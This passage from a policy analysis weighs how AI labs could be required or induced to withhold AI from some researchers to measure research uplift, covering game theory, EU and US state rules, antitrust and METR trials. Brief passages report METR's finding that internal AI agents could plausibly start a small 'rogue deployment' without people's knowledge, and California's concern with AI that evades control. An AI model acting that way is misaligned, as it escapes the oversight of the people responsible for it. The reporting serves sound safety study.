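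Equal shares would slow some labs more than others, because a lab that gets more help from AI loses more by giving it up. By the earlier formula for lost lead, a 5% program would set a lab with a labor uplift of 9 back about six days a year, and a lab with an uplift of 4 between four and five. If a law bound both, the first lab would fall behind the second by about a day and a half, instead of six days. If being ahead is worth 40 points, as in the earlier example, the first lab would lose about 0.65 points, so it would still gain a little from the law.

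A US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, but they are far enough behind that losing a week a year to them would matter little. With a law, the labs also wouldn't need an agreement among themselves, which could raise antitrust problems.

Each lab would do better still if it cheated while its rivals obeyed, so the duty needs a penalty. If F is the fine that a lab expects to pay for stopping, it obeys when

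$$V - D + F > R.$$

With the original numbers, the expected fine, F, has to be more than 3 points, where one point is the direct cost of the delay to the lab. If that cost were only a tenth of Anthropic's weekly revenue, or about $130 million, the expected fine would have to exceed $390 million. If a lab thought it had an even chance of escaping the fine if it stopped, the fine itself would have to exceed $780 million.

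### What the existing rules require

None of the three main sets of rules for frontier labs (the EU's code of practice and the state laws of California and New York) requires a lab to run an experiment on its own researchers. All three are mostly about planning and disclosure.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring labs to withhold AI from some researchers to measure its effect. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of large-scale risk. A company that signs the code agrees to evaluate its models with state-of-the-art methods. The examples given include human uplift studies, benchmarks, simulations and adversarial testing, but the company chooses which to use. An uplift study under the code would also more naturally test whether a model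 helps amateurs build a weapon than how much it speeds up the company's own staff.

The code's reporting rules are more useful here. Before a company puts a model on the market, it has to tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, how it has used the model to develop other models. It also has to outline how it will improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months. The AI Office gets the reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. So European officials may learn things about AI's role in research that Anthropic removed from METR's public report, but they wouldn't necessarily learn how much AI speeds up anyone's work.

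The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused, but the act binds all of them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and include requests for information and model recalls. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, enough to change the result of the game. But the Commission couldn't easily fine a lab for not running a trial that the code mentions only as an example.

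California's *SB 53* (2025) has a narrower aim. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that evades control. A model that doubles the pace of research doesn't pose a catastrophic risk under this definition unless it also makes such an incident more likely.

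Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The duty applies to assessments a lab has made, so a lab that never measures its uplift has no figure to report.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, copies much of this but is stricter in places. Developers have to describe in detail how they handle each risk, and a new state office has to agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the office the power to make rules. The office might be able to ask for better evidence about AI's effect on research. Ordering a lab to withhold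 AI from its staff would go well beyond the act's transparency duties, and a lab would probably challenge the order in court.

### The bills in Congress

The three main federal proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give regulators more power than the state laws do. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The article does not mention any power to order experiments on a lab's own staff.

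The FRONTIER Act would probably do the least to support a withholding program. As introduced in July, it called for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An auditor could check a withholding program that already existed, but requiring audits wouldn't oblige a lab to create one. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

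The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that can refuse approval can often get evidence it has no explicit right to demand, so in practice it might make a trial a condition of approval. Its legal power to do so would depend on what the final text let it consider. The regulator would also have to care about how a lab makes its next model, when its main job is to judge the one submitted for approval.

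The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is best suited to requiring such a trial. It would put government evaluators inside the labs, where they could see who was working without AI and whether the comparison was fair. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. To use that power sensibly, the government would need to know how much of the growth came from AI, so it would have a practical reason to order a trial. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if AI progress is twice as fast as before.

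None of this is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. If Congress can't yet agree on basic audits, it is unlikely to pass such an unusual requirement soon.

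### What researchers have recommended instead

Chan and colleagues, who have thought more than most about what labs should measure, don't ask governments to require trials. They recommend that companies and outside researchers start tracking a range of measures, with support from governments. They suggest giving governments confidential reports on how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions and what share of research spending goes to computing, along with the data on computing power and subversion mentioned earlier.

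They rate trials that compare people, AI, and people working with AI as moderately feasible. A lab would have to recruit skilled people, standardize how they work with AI, and give each group matching tasks. Because the trials would use evaluation tasks instead of the lab's real projects, they would disrupt its research less than a withholding program would, but also reveal less about that research.

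Secrecy is a likelier reason than difficulty for trials being missing from the government list. Chan and colleagues consider trial results only slightly to moderately sensitive but data on decisions and computing power highly sensitive, so a confidential channel matters more for those data. Difficulty alone can't explain the omission, because they give a lower feasibility rating, low to moderate, to two measures that are on the list, the ones on high-stakes decisions and subversion. A withholding program on real projects would be more sensitive than the trials they rated, because it would show how fast a particular lab's research was speeding up, so it would belong on the confidential list more than their trials do.

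They also suggest that governments could combine the reports into industry-wide totals. This would protect labs less than it seems to, because if three labs reported their uplift and a government published the average, each lab could use its own figure to calculate the average of the other two. Publishing only a broad range, such as "between 3 and 6", would reduce this problem and still give lawmakers most of the information they need.

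Chan and colleagues also warn that companies might understate how far they have automated research because they fear government intervention. A legal duty gives a lab a reason to run the program, but it may also give it a reason to want a low result. They propose that independent organizations check the figures or collect the data themselves under a standard procedure.

### Writing the program into a safety framework

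A lab could write a withholding program into its safety framework without waiting for a new law. OpenAI's framework already has a threshold that such a program could help test. According to Chan and colleagues, its "High" threshold for AI that improves itself is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. That is close to a definition of labor uplift. A trial that withheld AI from some researchers wouldn't recreate 2024, but it would be a more direct test than a benchmark of whether a model had reached the threshold.

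In California, such a promise would have some legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework promised a 1% withheld share and the lab secretly stopped, it could owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Then telling the public that the program was still running could be a further violation. Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents could report it, and the lab couldn't legally punish them for doing so. This addresses one weakness of a voluntary program, that a lab can end it without telling anyone.

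The lab could still end the program openly, as long as it published the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The law doesn't require anyone to approve the change and sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors don't do this" would probably be enough. The lab could also keep the change quiet for up to 30 days, which might be useful in a close race.

The penalties are also tiny. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, $1 million is about eight minutes of sales, and New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations is under half an hour. In either state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A lab that obeyed would do so mainly to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit, which may well matter more to it than the fine.

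California considered a stronger version of the law, with a maximum penalty of $10 million that lawmakers later lowered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a requirement for annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations* confirms that the final law left audits out. The audits would have helped a withholding program far more than the larger fine, because an outsider who reads only the framework can't tell whether anyone is working without AI.

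A lab can also word its commitment so loosely that it could hardly breach it, such as "we aim to study AI's effect on our research" instead of "we will withhold AI from 1% of research hours." Or it can put the commitment in a document other than the framework the law requires. The law covers protocols for catastrophic risks, and a lab could argue that a productivity experiment isn't such a protocol. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If it added a withholding program only to the Responsible Scaling Policy, it might have no legal duty to continue the program.

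The EU's code would make changes harder to hide. A signatory has to record how and why it changed its framework, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. It also has to review at least once a year whether it followed the framework, and list any lapses, with reasons. These rules would quickly alert a regulator that can impose much larger fines, although it would still need a legal ground for objecting.

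A lab that wanted to bind itself could make its promise harder to withdraw by stating in its framework that any cut to the program takes effect only 90 days after the lab announces it. Dropping the program sooner would breach the framework, and rivals, staff and journalists would have three months to object. No court seems to have ruled on a clause like this, and a lab might claim that it could delete the notice period like any other part of the framework.

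### Late drug trials

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs for serious illnesses early, based on an indirect sign such as shrinking tumors, on condition that the manufacturer later confirms the benefit in a further trial. Once the drug is on sale, the manufacturer has less reason to hurry the trial, because a good result only lets it keep selling the drug and a bad one may take the drug off the market.

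Many of the trials ran late. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed 278 of these approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). The trials were unfinished for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, and one was almost 12 years late. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

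Congress tightened the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA must now set the conditions for the trial by the time it approves the drug, and these can include an enrollment target and a completion date. It can also require the trial to be under way before approval. Manufacturers must report their progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is illegal. The Act also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

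The record is better evidence for a legal duty than it first appears. Only 35 of the 278 approvals (13%) had an overdue trial when the inspector general looked, so in most cases the company had either done what it promised or still had time to. Hardly any lab has volunteered anything comparable. But drug companies had a strong reason to comply, because the FDA could withdraw a drug's approval. A lab that neglected a withholding program would face no similar penalty unless the law made its right to release or use a model depend on running the program.

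Delay would also do more damage to an uplift trial at a lab than to a drug trial, because three years later the drug will be the same but nobody will be using the models. Patients often don't want to join a trial in which they might go without a drug that their doctor can already prescribe, and researchers feel much the same about going without AI. The FDA can help with both problems by requiring a trial to start before it approves a drug. The equivalent for a lab would be a rule that it can't give its staff a new model until it has randomly chosen who will work without AI.

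### What a workable duty would have to fix

A one-line law requiring labs to "measure the effect of AI by randomized trial" would leave almost every important decision to them. The draft below is illustrative and based on the estimates in earlier sections.

| Term | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Withheld share | 1% of research hours in every quarter, drawn at random from all teams |
| Duration | Three years, with the first draw before staff get the lab's next major model |
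| Outcome | Hours worked and days from start to finish, on tasks that the lab lists before the draw, with quality graded by people who don't know who used AI |
| Auditor | An outside organization that the lab doesn't choose, which makes the draw, keeps the raw data and reports every quarter |
| Stopping rule | The regulator ends the program for all labs at once. A lab may suspend it for up to two weeks in a security emergency and must make up the hours |

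The share is low because a lab is more likely to obey a less burdensome rule. But a small lab would then finish few projects without AI. The lab with 1,000 researchers in the earlier example would finish about 120 a year, while a lab with 200 would finish only 24. The smaller lab would need 64 to match the precision of METR's first trial, which would mean withholding AI for 2.7% of its researchers' time. The law could fix the number of projects, which puts a heavier burden on small labs, or fix the share and accept less precise results from them. Fixing the share is better if lawmakers mainly want a figure for the whole industry, since they can combine the labs' results.

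The part of the requirement that defines the outcome needs the most careful wording. In the earlier example of a ten-week project, AI made the coding ten times faster but the whole project only 1.8 times faster. A lab that could choose between those measures after seeing the results could report whichever suited it. Recording both takes little extra work.

The stopping rule should let a lab end the experiment once it has become pointless. That might be when people without AI can't finish most of the tasks, or when AI does so much research alone that a person working without it is no longer a sensible comparison. The rule should not let a lab stop because a rival has released a new model, since that is the situation the duty exists for.

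### Complying in name only

A lab could comply with a loosely written duty while learning little of use, most easily by withholding AI only from unimportant work. It could assign its 1% to old internal tools, documentation and side projects, while everyone working on the next model kept their agents. The lab would meet its quota and lose almost none of its lead, but the uplift it reported would be for work that doesn't matter.

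That figure could be wrong in either direction. Important projects probably get the best models and the most chips, so leaving them out could make AI look less useful than it is. But Kwa's estimate allowed for AI helping less with high-stakes code, and if it does help less there, leaving out the important work would make AI look more useful than it is. A regulator couldn't correct the figure without knowing which effect was larger.

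A lab that wanted a low figure could get one more reliably by choosing tasks that AI barely helps with. If 80% of a lab's work, measured by how long it would take by hand, goes ten times faster with AI and the other 20% goes only 1.2 times faster, the true uplift is about 4. A lab that withheld AI only from the second kind of work would report an uplift of 1.2. With a withheld share of 5%, it would also lose less than 1% of its labor instead of nearly 4%.

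Exemptions could do similar damage even if the draw were random. Suppose ten tasks take equally long with AI, which speeds up nine of them threefold and the tenth 30-fold. The overall uplift is 5.7. If managers may exempt one task in ten as urgent, and they choose the one that would take longest without AI, the measured uplift falls to 3. Each exemption might look reasonable by itself, so the auditor should record them all. The law should also require the lab to report how the results would change if the exempted tasks had taken as long without AI as their managers had forecast.

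Other tricks depend on what counts as using AI. A lab might turn off its coding agent but leave on an editor that completes whole functions, or let a researcher working without AI ask a colleague to run a prompt. It might also assign the work without AI to new hires, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

An auditor could catch much of this before seeing any results. If the draw was fair, the projects done with and without AI should be similar, on average, in computing budget, staff seniority and priority within the lab. A large difference would suggest that someone had interfered. The auditor could also check usage logs to see whether people in the group without AI had used it anyway, at least on the lab's own systems.

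No auditor could make the researchers cooperate, though. A law can bind the company, but a researcher who hates working without AI can drag out the task, secretly use a personal account or leave for another job. If every lab has the same duty, moving to a rival doesn't help, which is another advantage of a general law over a program at a single lab. Researchers could still leave for a startup, because both state laws apply their framework duty only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new company with a few dozen excellent researchers could promise them that they would never have to work without AI.

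## The view that labs should commit together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could promise one another to withhold AI from 5% of their research time, without waiting for Congress to act. Each would lose about a week of progress a year, but so would its closest rivals, so none of them would fall far behind the others. Their models would come out slightly later, which would cost them revenue, but lost revenue was the smaller part of the loss in the two-lab game. Nobody seems to have proposed a joint withholding program, so the case for one here is reconstructed from game theory and from proposals to slow AI development together.

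Anthropic has already offered its rivals a similar deal on a far more drastic step. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner". A lab that would stop training on that condition should find it easy to withhold AI from a twentieth of its research on the same condition. But nobody has met the condition, so Anthropic has not yet had to act on its offer.

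### Choosing again every month

Both labs stopped withholding AI from some researchers in the two-lab game partly because they chose only once. Suppose they choose every month, and each continues withholding it until it learns that the other has stopped, then stops for good. A lab that continues gets 1 point every month, while a lab that stops first gets 4 points in the first month and nothing after that.

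Which is better depends on how much the lab cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it puts on next month's points compared with this month's. If δ is 0.9, a point next month is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the month after is worth 0.81. Keeping the promise forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 4. So the lab continues if

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge 4, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \frac{3}{4}.$$

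Most companies care about next month at least that much. But the calculation assumes that the rival notices the breach before the next month's choice. If cheating goes unseen for n months, the cheating lab collects 4 points in each of them, and continuing is better only if

$$\delta^n \ge \frac{3}{4}.$$

At a monthly weight δ of 0.95, δ⁵ is 0.77 and δ⁶ is 0.74, so the rival has to find the breach within five months. If inspectors came only once a year, the monthly weight would have to be about 0.98.

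The threshold of 3/4 comes from the invented payoffs. In the earlier notation it is 1 − (V − D)/R, so it is lower when falling behind matters less. For a 5% program between two level labs, the earlier estimate of R was 2.5 to 3 points instead of 4. The rival would then have seven to nine months to find the breach.

Sharing the results could make cheating more or less tempting. If one lab's results can fully replace the other's, a lab that secretly stops loses no information and gets 6 points a month, so the rival has to catch it within three months. If each lab's results are worth another 2 points to the other, honest labs get 3 points a month and the rival has 13 months to catch a cheater. Labs would probably be somewhere in between, since a lab can learn something from its rival's uplift, but not how well its own tools work.

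A rule that ends the program forever after one breach is also dangerous when labs can be wrong about breaches. If there were a 5% chance each month that one lab wrongly accused the other and quit, the limit would fall from five months to two. A better rule would suspend the program for a few months and then restart it, as long as the suspension hurt enough to deter cheating.

### If the race may end soon

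A lab also has to discount next month's points by the chance that the race will be over by then. One lab might automate its research and get too far ahead to catch, or a government might step in. If a lab is otherwise perfectly patient and the race has a 5% chance of ending each month, the lab gives next month's points a weight of 0.95 and expects the race to last 20 months. If the chance is 10%, the rival has to catch a breach within two months for the commitment to hold. Above 25%, the expected length of the race is less than four months, and even monthly detection isn't enough.

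The payoffs would probably change too. Being ahead when the race ends may be worth far more than being ahead in an ordinary month, so R would rise just as the weight falls. A known end date would be worse still, because neither lab would have a reason to continue in the last month. Neither would then lose anything by stopping a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every month before that, so the agreement needs an end date that nobody can predict.

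This is a problem for a withholding program, because its own results could convince the labs that the end is near. If the pooled data showed labor uplift rising from 4 to 16 in a year, each lab would have reason to expect that someone would soon gain a decisive lead, and so reason to stop withholding. Labs already have some reason to think this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. But he also hoped that slowing down could gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If rivals share that view of the timing, the race is still long enough for monthly promises to work.

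### Outsiders, leaders and followers

If only OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to withhold AI from some of their researchers, each would still fall behind Google almost as fast as if it had acted alone. So an agreement would need to include at least those three labs, and perhaps Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Chinese labs matter less because they are months behind.

Adding members also adds ways for the program to fail, so a joint program isn't automatically more stable. In an earlier illustration, a single lab with a 95% chance of renewing its program each month had a 54% chance of keeping it for a year. If three labs each had that chance, independently, and one exit ended the program for all, it would have only a 16% chance of lasting a year. The agreement would have to raise each lab's monthly chance above 98% to do as well as one lab acting alone. It might well do so, since the main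 reason to quit would be gone.

Leaders and followers may also want different things, because an agreement that preserves everyone's position favors whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slower race was the one winning it. This objection is weaker for a withholding program than for a general slowdown, because a follower that would have caught up in ten months would still catch up in about ten months. The lead also changes so often that a lab can't be sure whether it will be ahead or behind next spring.

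The more practical dispute would be over the share of research time from which each lab withholds AI. As with a legal duty, equal shares would make a lab with a higher uplift lose more days. A lab with an uplift of 4 would have to withhold AI from about 6.7% of its research time to lose as many days as a lab with an uplift of 9 and a 5% share. Setting shares to equalize the days lost would be fairer but easier to manipulate, because each lab would have a reason to exaggerate its uplift to get a smaller share.

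### Proving that people worked without AI

Checking a withholding program is harder than checking a pause. Inspectors can confirm that a training run has stopped by looking at the chips, but to confirm that a researcher had no help from AI, they have to rule out any use that the lab's records wouldn't show, such as on a personal laptop.

Random checks would catch a lab that cheated on a large scale. Suppose an inspector picks 20 working days at random each month from those assigned to go without AI, and reviews the logs and screen recordings. In METR's first trial, 3 of 54 recordings showed people breaking the rules, even though the developers were not in a race. At that rate, an honest lab would have about 6 breaches in 100 checks over five months. A lab that let people use AI on a fifth of the days would have about 20, if the recordings showed them all. The inspector could easily tell these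 labs apart, but an agreement that treated every breach as cheating would collapse in the first month or two, even if every lab were honest.

The inspectors would have to work inside the labs all the time. Amodei's essay proposed something like this for pacing in general, giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to each company, like the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), embedded evaluators have since begun work there, and a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. If every lab had evaluators, checking the withheld work would add little to their job. While only one lab has them, its rivals can verify what it does without being open to the same check.

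Amodei also described how good practices can spread without an agreement between labs. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Competition for hires would probably discourage withholding programs, though, since a lab could recruit researchers by telling them it had dropped its program.

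### What rivals have done together so far

METR has already persuaded four rival labs to let it examine them at the same time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. METR was investigating whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very robust.

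This is good evidence that close competitors will let one outsider collect sensitive information about their research. They accepted that METR could publish the industry-wide report without their approval, although each company decided which of its own secrets could appear in it.

The terms would not sustain a withholding program, however. Any company could leave partway through without METR telling anyone, whereas the repeated game works only if every lab finds out when another one leaves. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it acknowledged that its need for good relationships with them had affected the design. The assessment lasted one month, and METR tentatively planned the next for late 2026. That gap of about nine months would be too long to deter cheating at a weight of 0.95. The companies also didn't have to give up any tools, so their participation is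 only weak evidence that they would accept a slowdown.

The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed on November 9, 2026, has more signers but requires less of them. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. It sets no deadlines, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration doesn't mention experiments on how much AI speeds up research.

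Even the list of signers is uncertain. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked effective enforcement. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Without Google, the signers couldn't form the agreement that a withholding program needs. They could still use the common framework to agree on a standard method for measuring uplift, which would make a later agreement easier to write.

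### The call to slow down and the lawsuit

Labs that want to coordinate face both legal and strategic problems. In late July 2026, AI lab employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

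In his September 12 essay, Dario Amodei went further and called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them, which would require an antitrust waiver. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said that day that they agreed.

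Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. A court may decide that replying to an essay isn't an agreement. Still, if a few public replies can lead to a lawsuit, a signed pact to withhold AI could too.

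Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause risks falling into that group because the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

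A safety motive might not make a joint commitment legal. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the defense. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a lab's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

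### Whether measuring is legally safer than slowing

An agreement to measure is probably easier to defend. Its purpose is to produce information that helps each lab spend its research budget better, and a lab could argue for it on that basis without claiming that competition itself is dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends that antitrust policy allow joint safety testing and information sharing, which are similar to such an agreement. A 1% program would slow each lab by little more than a day a year.

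Withholding AI from some researchers slows research, and the best economic argument for doing it jointly is that it slows every lab equally. An antitrust plaintiff would cite that argument against the labs. If a court treated the agreement as a limit on output, the small size of the slowdown might not matter. Labs could reduce this risk by withholding AI from the smallest share of researchers that gives a precise enough measurement, and by recording how they calculated that share. A share of 5% would be harder to justify if 1% were enough.

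A separate problem is that rivals would learn from the results how productive one another's researchers are. An auditor could again publish only a broad range for the industry, but that would make the results less useful to each member.

Felstead found that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. The same is probably true of a withholding program, as outlined in the table.

| Arrangement | What would keep a lab in it | Likely antitrust risk |
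|---|---|---|
| Each lab runs its own program, publishes its results and watches the others | The expectation that rivals will stop if it does | Low, if the labs really decide separately |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor | The contract and the auditor's reports | Moderate |
| The labs sign a pact with set shares, inspections and penalties | The penalties, and rivals' right to inspect | Highest, though lower than for a pact to pause |

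As Felstead points out about pauses, the features that make an agreement work, such as verification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence that an agreement exists. The first arrangement in the table, the repeated game, partly avoids this because neither lab signs anything. Each continues because it can see that the other has continued, so each lab's published and independently checked program could in principle give the other a reason to continue. Labs that tried this would have to avoid discussing it with one another, and after September they might be nervous about discussing it even in public.

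For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a special exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One thought a standard-setting organization might address safety concerns within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third objected to any weighing of safety against competition, and at least one was open to a formal exemption.

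Several panelists suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. A withholding program suits this procedure better than a general slowdown does, because the labs could specify the share of researchers affected, the duration and who sees the data. But a favorable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The labs may also get some general guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the antitrust agencies were updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

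An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt in Congress. But the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the labs' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, and the administration was also critical, judging by the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Labs would probably wait a long time for an exemption, so those that want a joint program would do better to design one that doesn't need it.

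### Sharing models instead

A different proposal, called internal model transparency, would reduce the reward for racing instead of asking labs to hold back together. Once a lab started using a model internally, a regulation would require the lab to offer it to researchers at other labs. The lab with the best coding model couldn't use it to pull ahead in research, because its rivals would be using it too. Each lab would have less reason to spend money automating AI research and more reason to let another lab do it.

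Sharing would help a withholding program by lowering R. If it reduced the value of being ahead from the earlier 40 points to less than about 14, a lab would keep running a 5% program without an agreement. Labs would also get more similar help from AI, so withholding it from the same share of researchers at each lab would slow them more equally.

Compliance would be easier to check in one respect, because a rival can test whether it has access to a model more easily than it can prove that people worked without one. But a lab could offer a weakened version or charge an absurd price, and outsiders might not know which models it was using. Labs would also still want better coding models to sell. In the short run, sharing would give the labs that are behind a better tool and so probably speed up the industry, the opposite of what people calling for a slowdown want.

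Sharing wouldn't measure AI's effect by itself either, but it would let each lab stagger its researchers' access to its rivals' new models as well as its own.

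## The view that outsiders should run or pay for the experiment

A trial on people who don't work at a frontier lab would not reduce any lab's lead. It requires only funding, not a law or a pact. Outsiders could also run a trial on a lab's own staff, or pay the lab for the work it loses during one.

| Design | Work it measures | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Outside participants do comparable tasks | Outsiders' work, usually with released models | Nothing |
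| Outside evaluators run a trial on lab staff | The lab's real research | Some lead and some secrecy |
| A funder compensates the lab | The lab's real research | Some lead, in return for money or chips |

The general case for outside funding is that some measurements benefit everyone, but no one enough to pay for them. Paskov and colleagues think public and philanthropic funders are uniquely placed to support such work. A withholding program would produce this kind of measurement, since much of its value would go to governments and others outside the lab.

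### METR's second trial

METR has already found it hard to get outsiders to work without AI, even for money. In August 2025 it began a second trial, which collected data from 57 developers, 10 from its first trial and 47 new. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 open-source projects, and METR again chose at random whether each task allowed AI. It cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to labor uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

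METR called the result unreliable because the people and tasks that AI helps most were probably missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out even one such task in ten can hide much of the effect, as with the exemptions for urgent work discussed earlier.

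Other problems appeared after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This partly undoes the randomization, because the tasks completed without AI are the ones developers were willing to do by hand. Hours also became hard to count, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If someone works on two tasks at once and reports the same two hours for both, AI looks half as useful as it was.

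METR concluded that the true uplift was probably higher than its estimates. It thought that most developers and tasks were unaffected, which limits the error, but that it was likely missing the heaviest users of AI. Researchers at a frontier lab would mostly be such heavy users.

### How far higher pay would help

METR attributed the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, and thought the lower pay had probably contributed. Both changed between the two trials, so METR can't separate their effects with the data it has. It could measure the effect of pay by randomly offering some people $50 and others $150.

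Pay could matter a lot for the tasks that people hide. At $50 an hour, the developer with the 20-hour task would earn $900 more for doing it by hand, in exchange for 18 extra hours. If those hours are worth $100 each elsewhere, the developer loses $900. At $150 an hour the same developer gains $900, and has a reason to submit the task. (An hourly rate that high also rewards people for working slowly, so the trial would have to check how they spent the time.)

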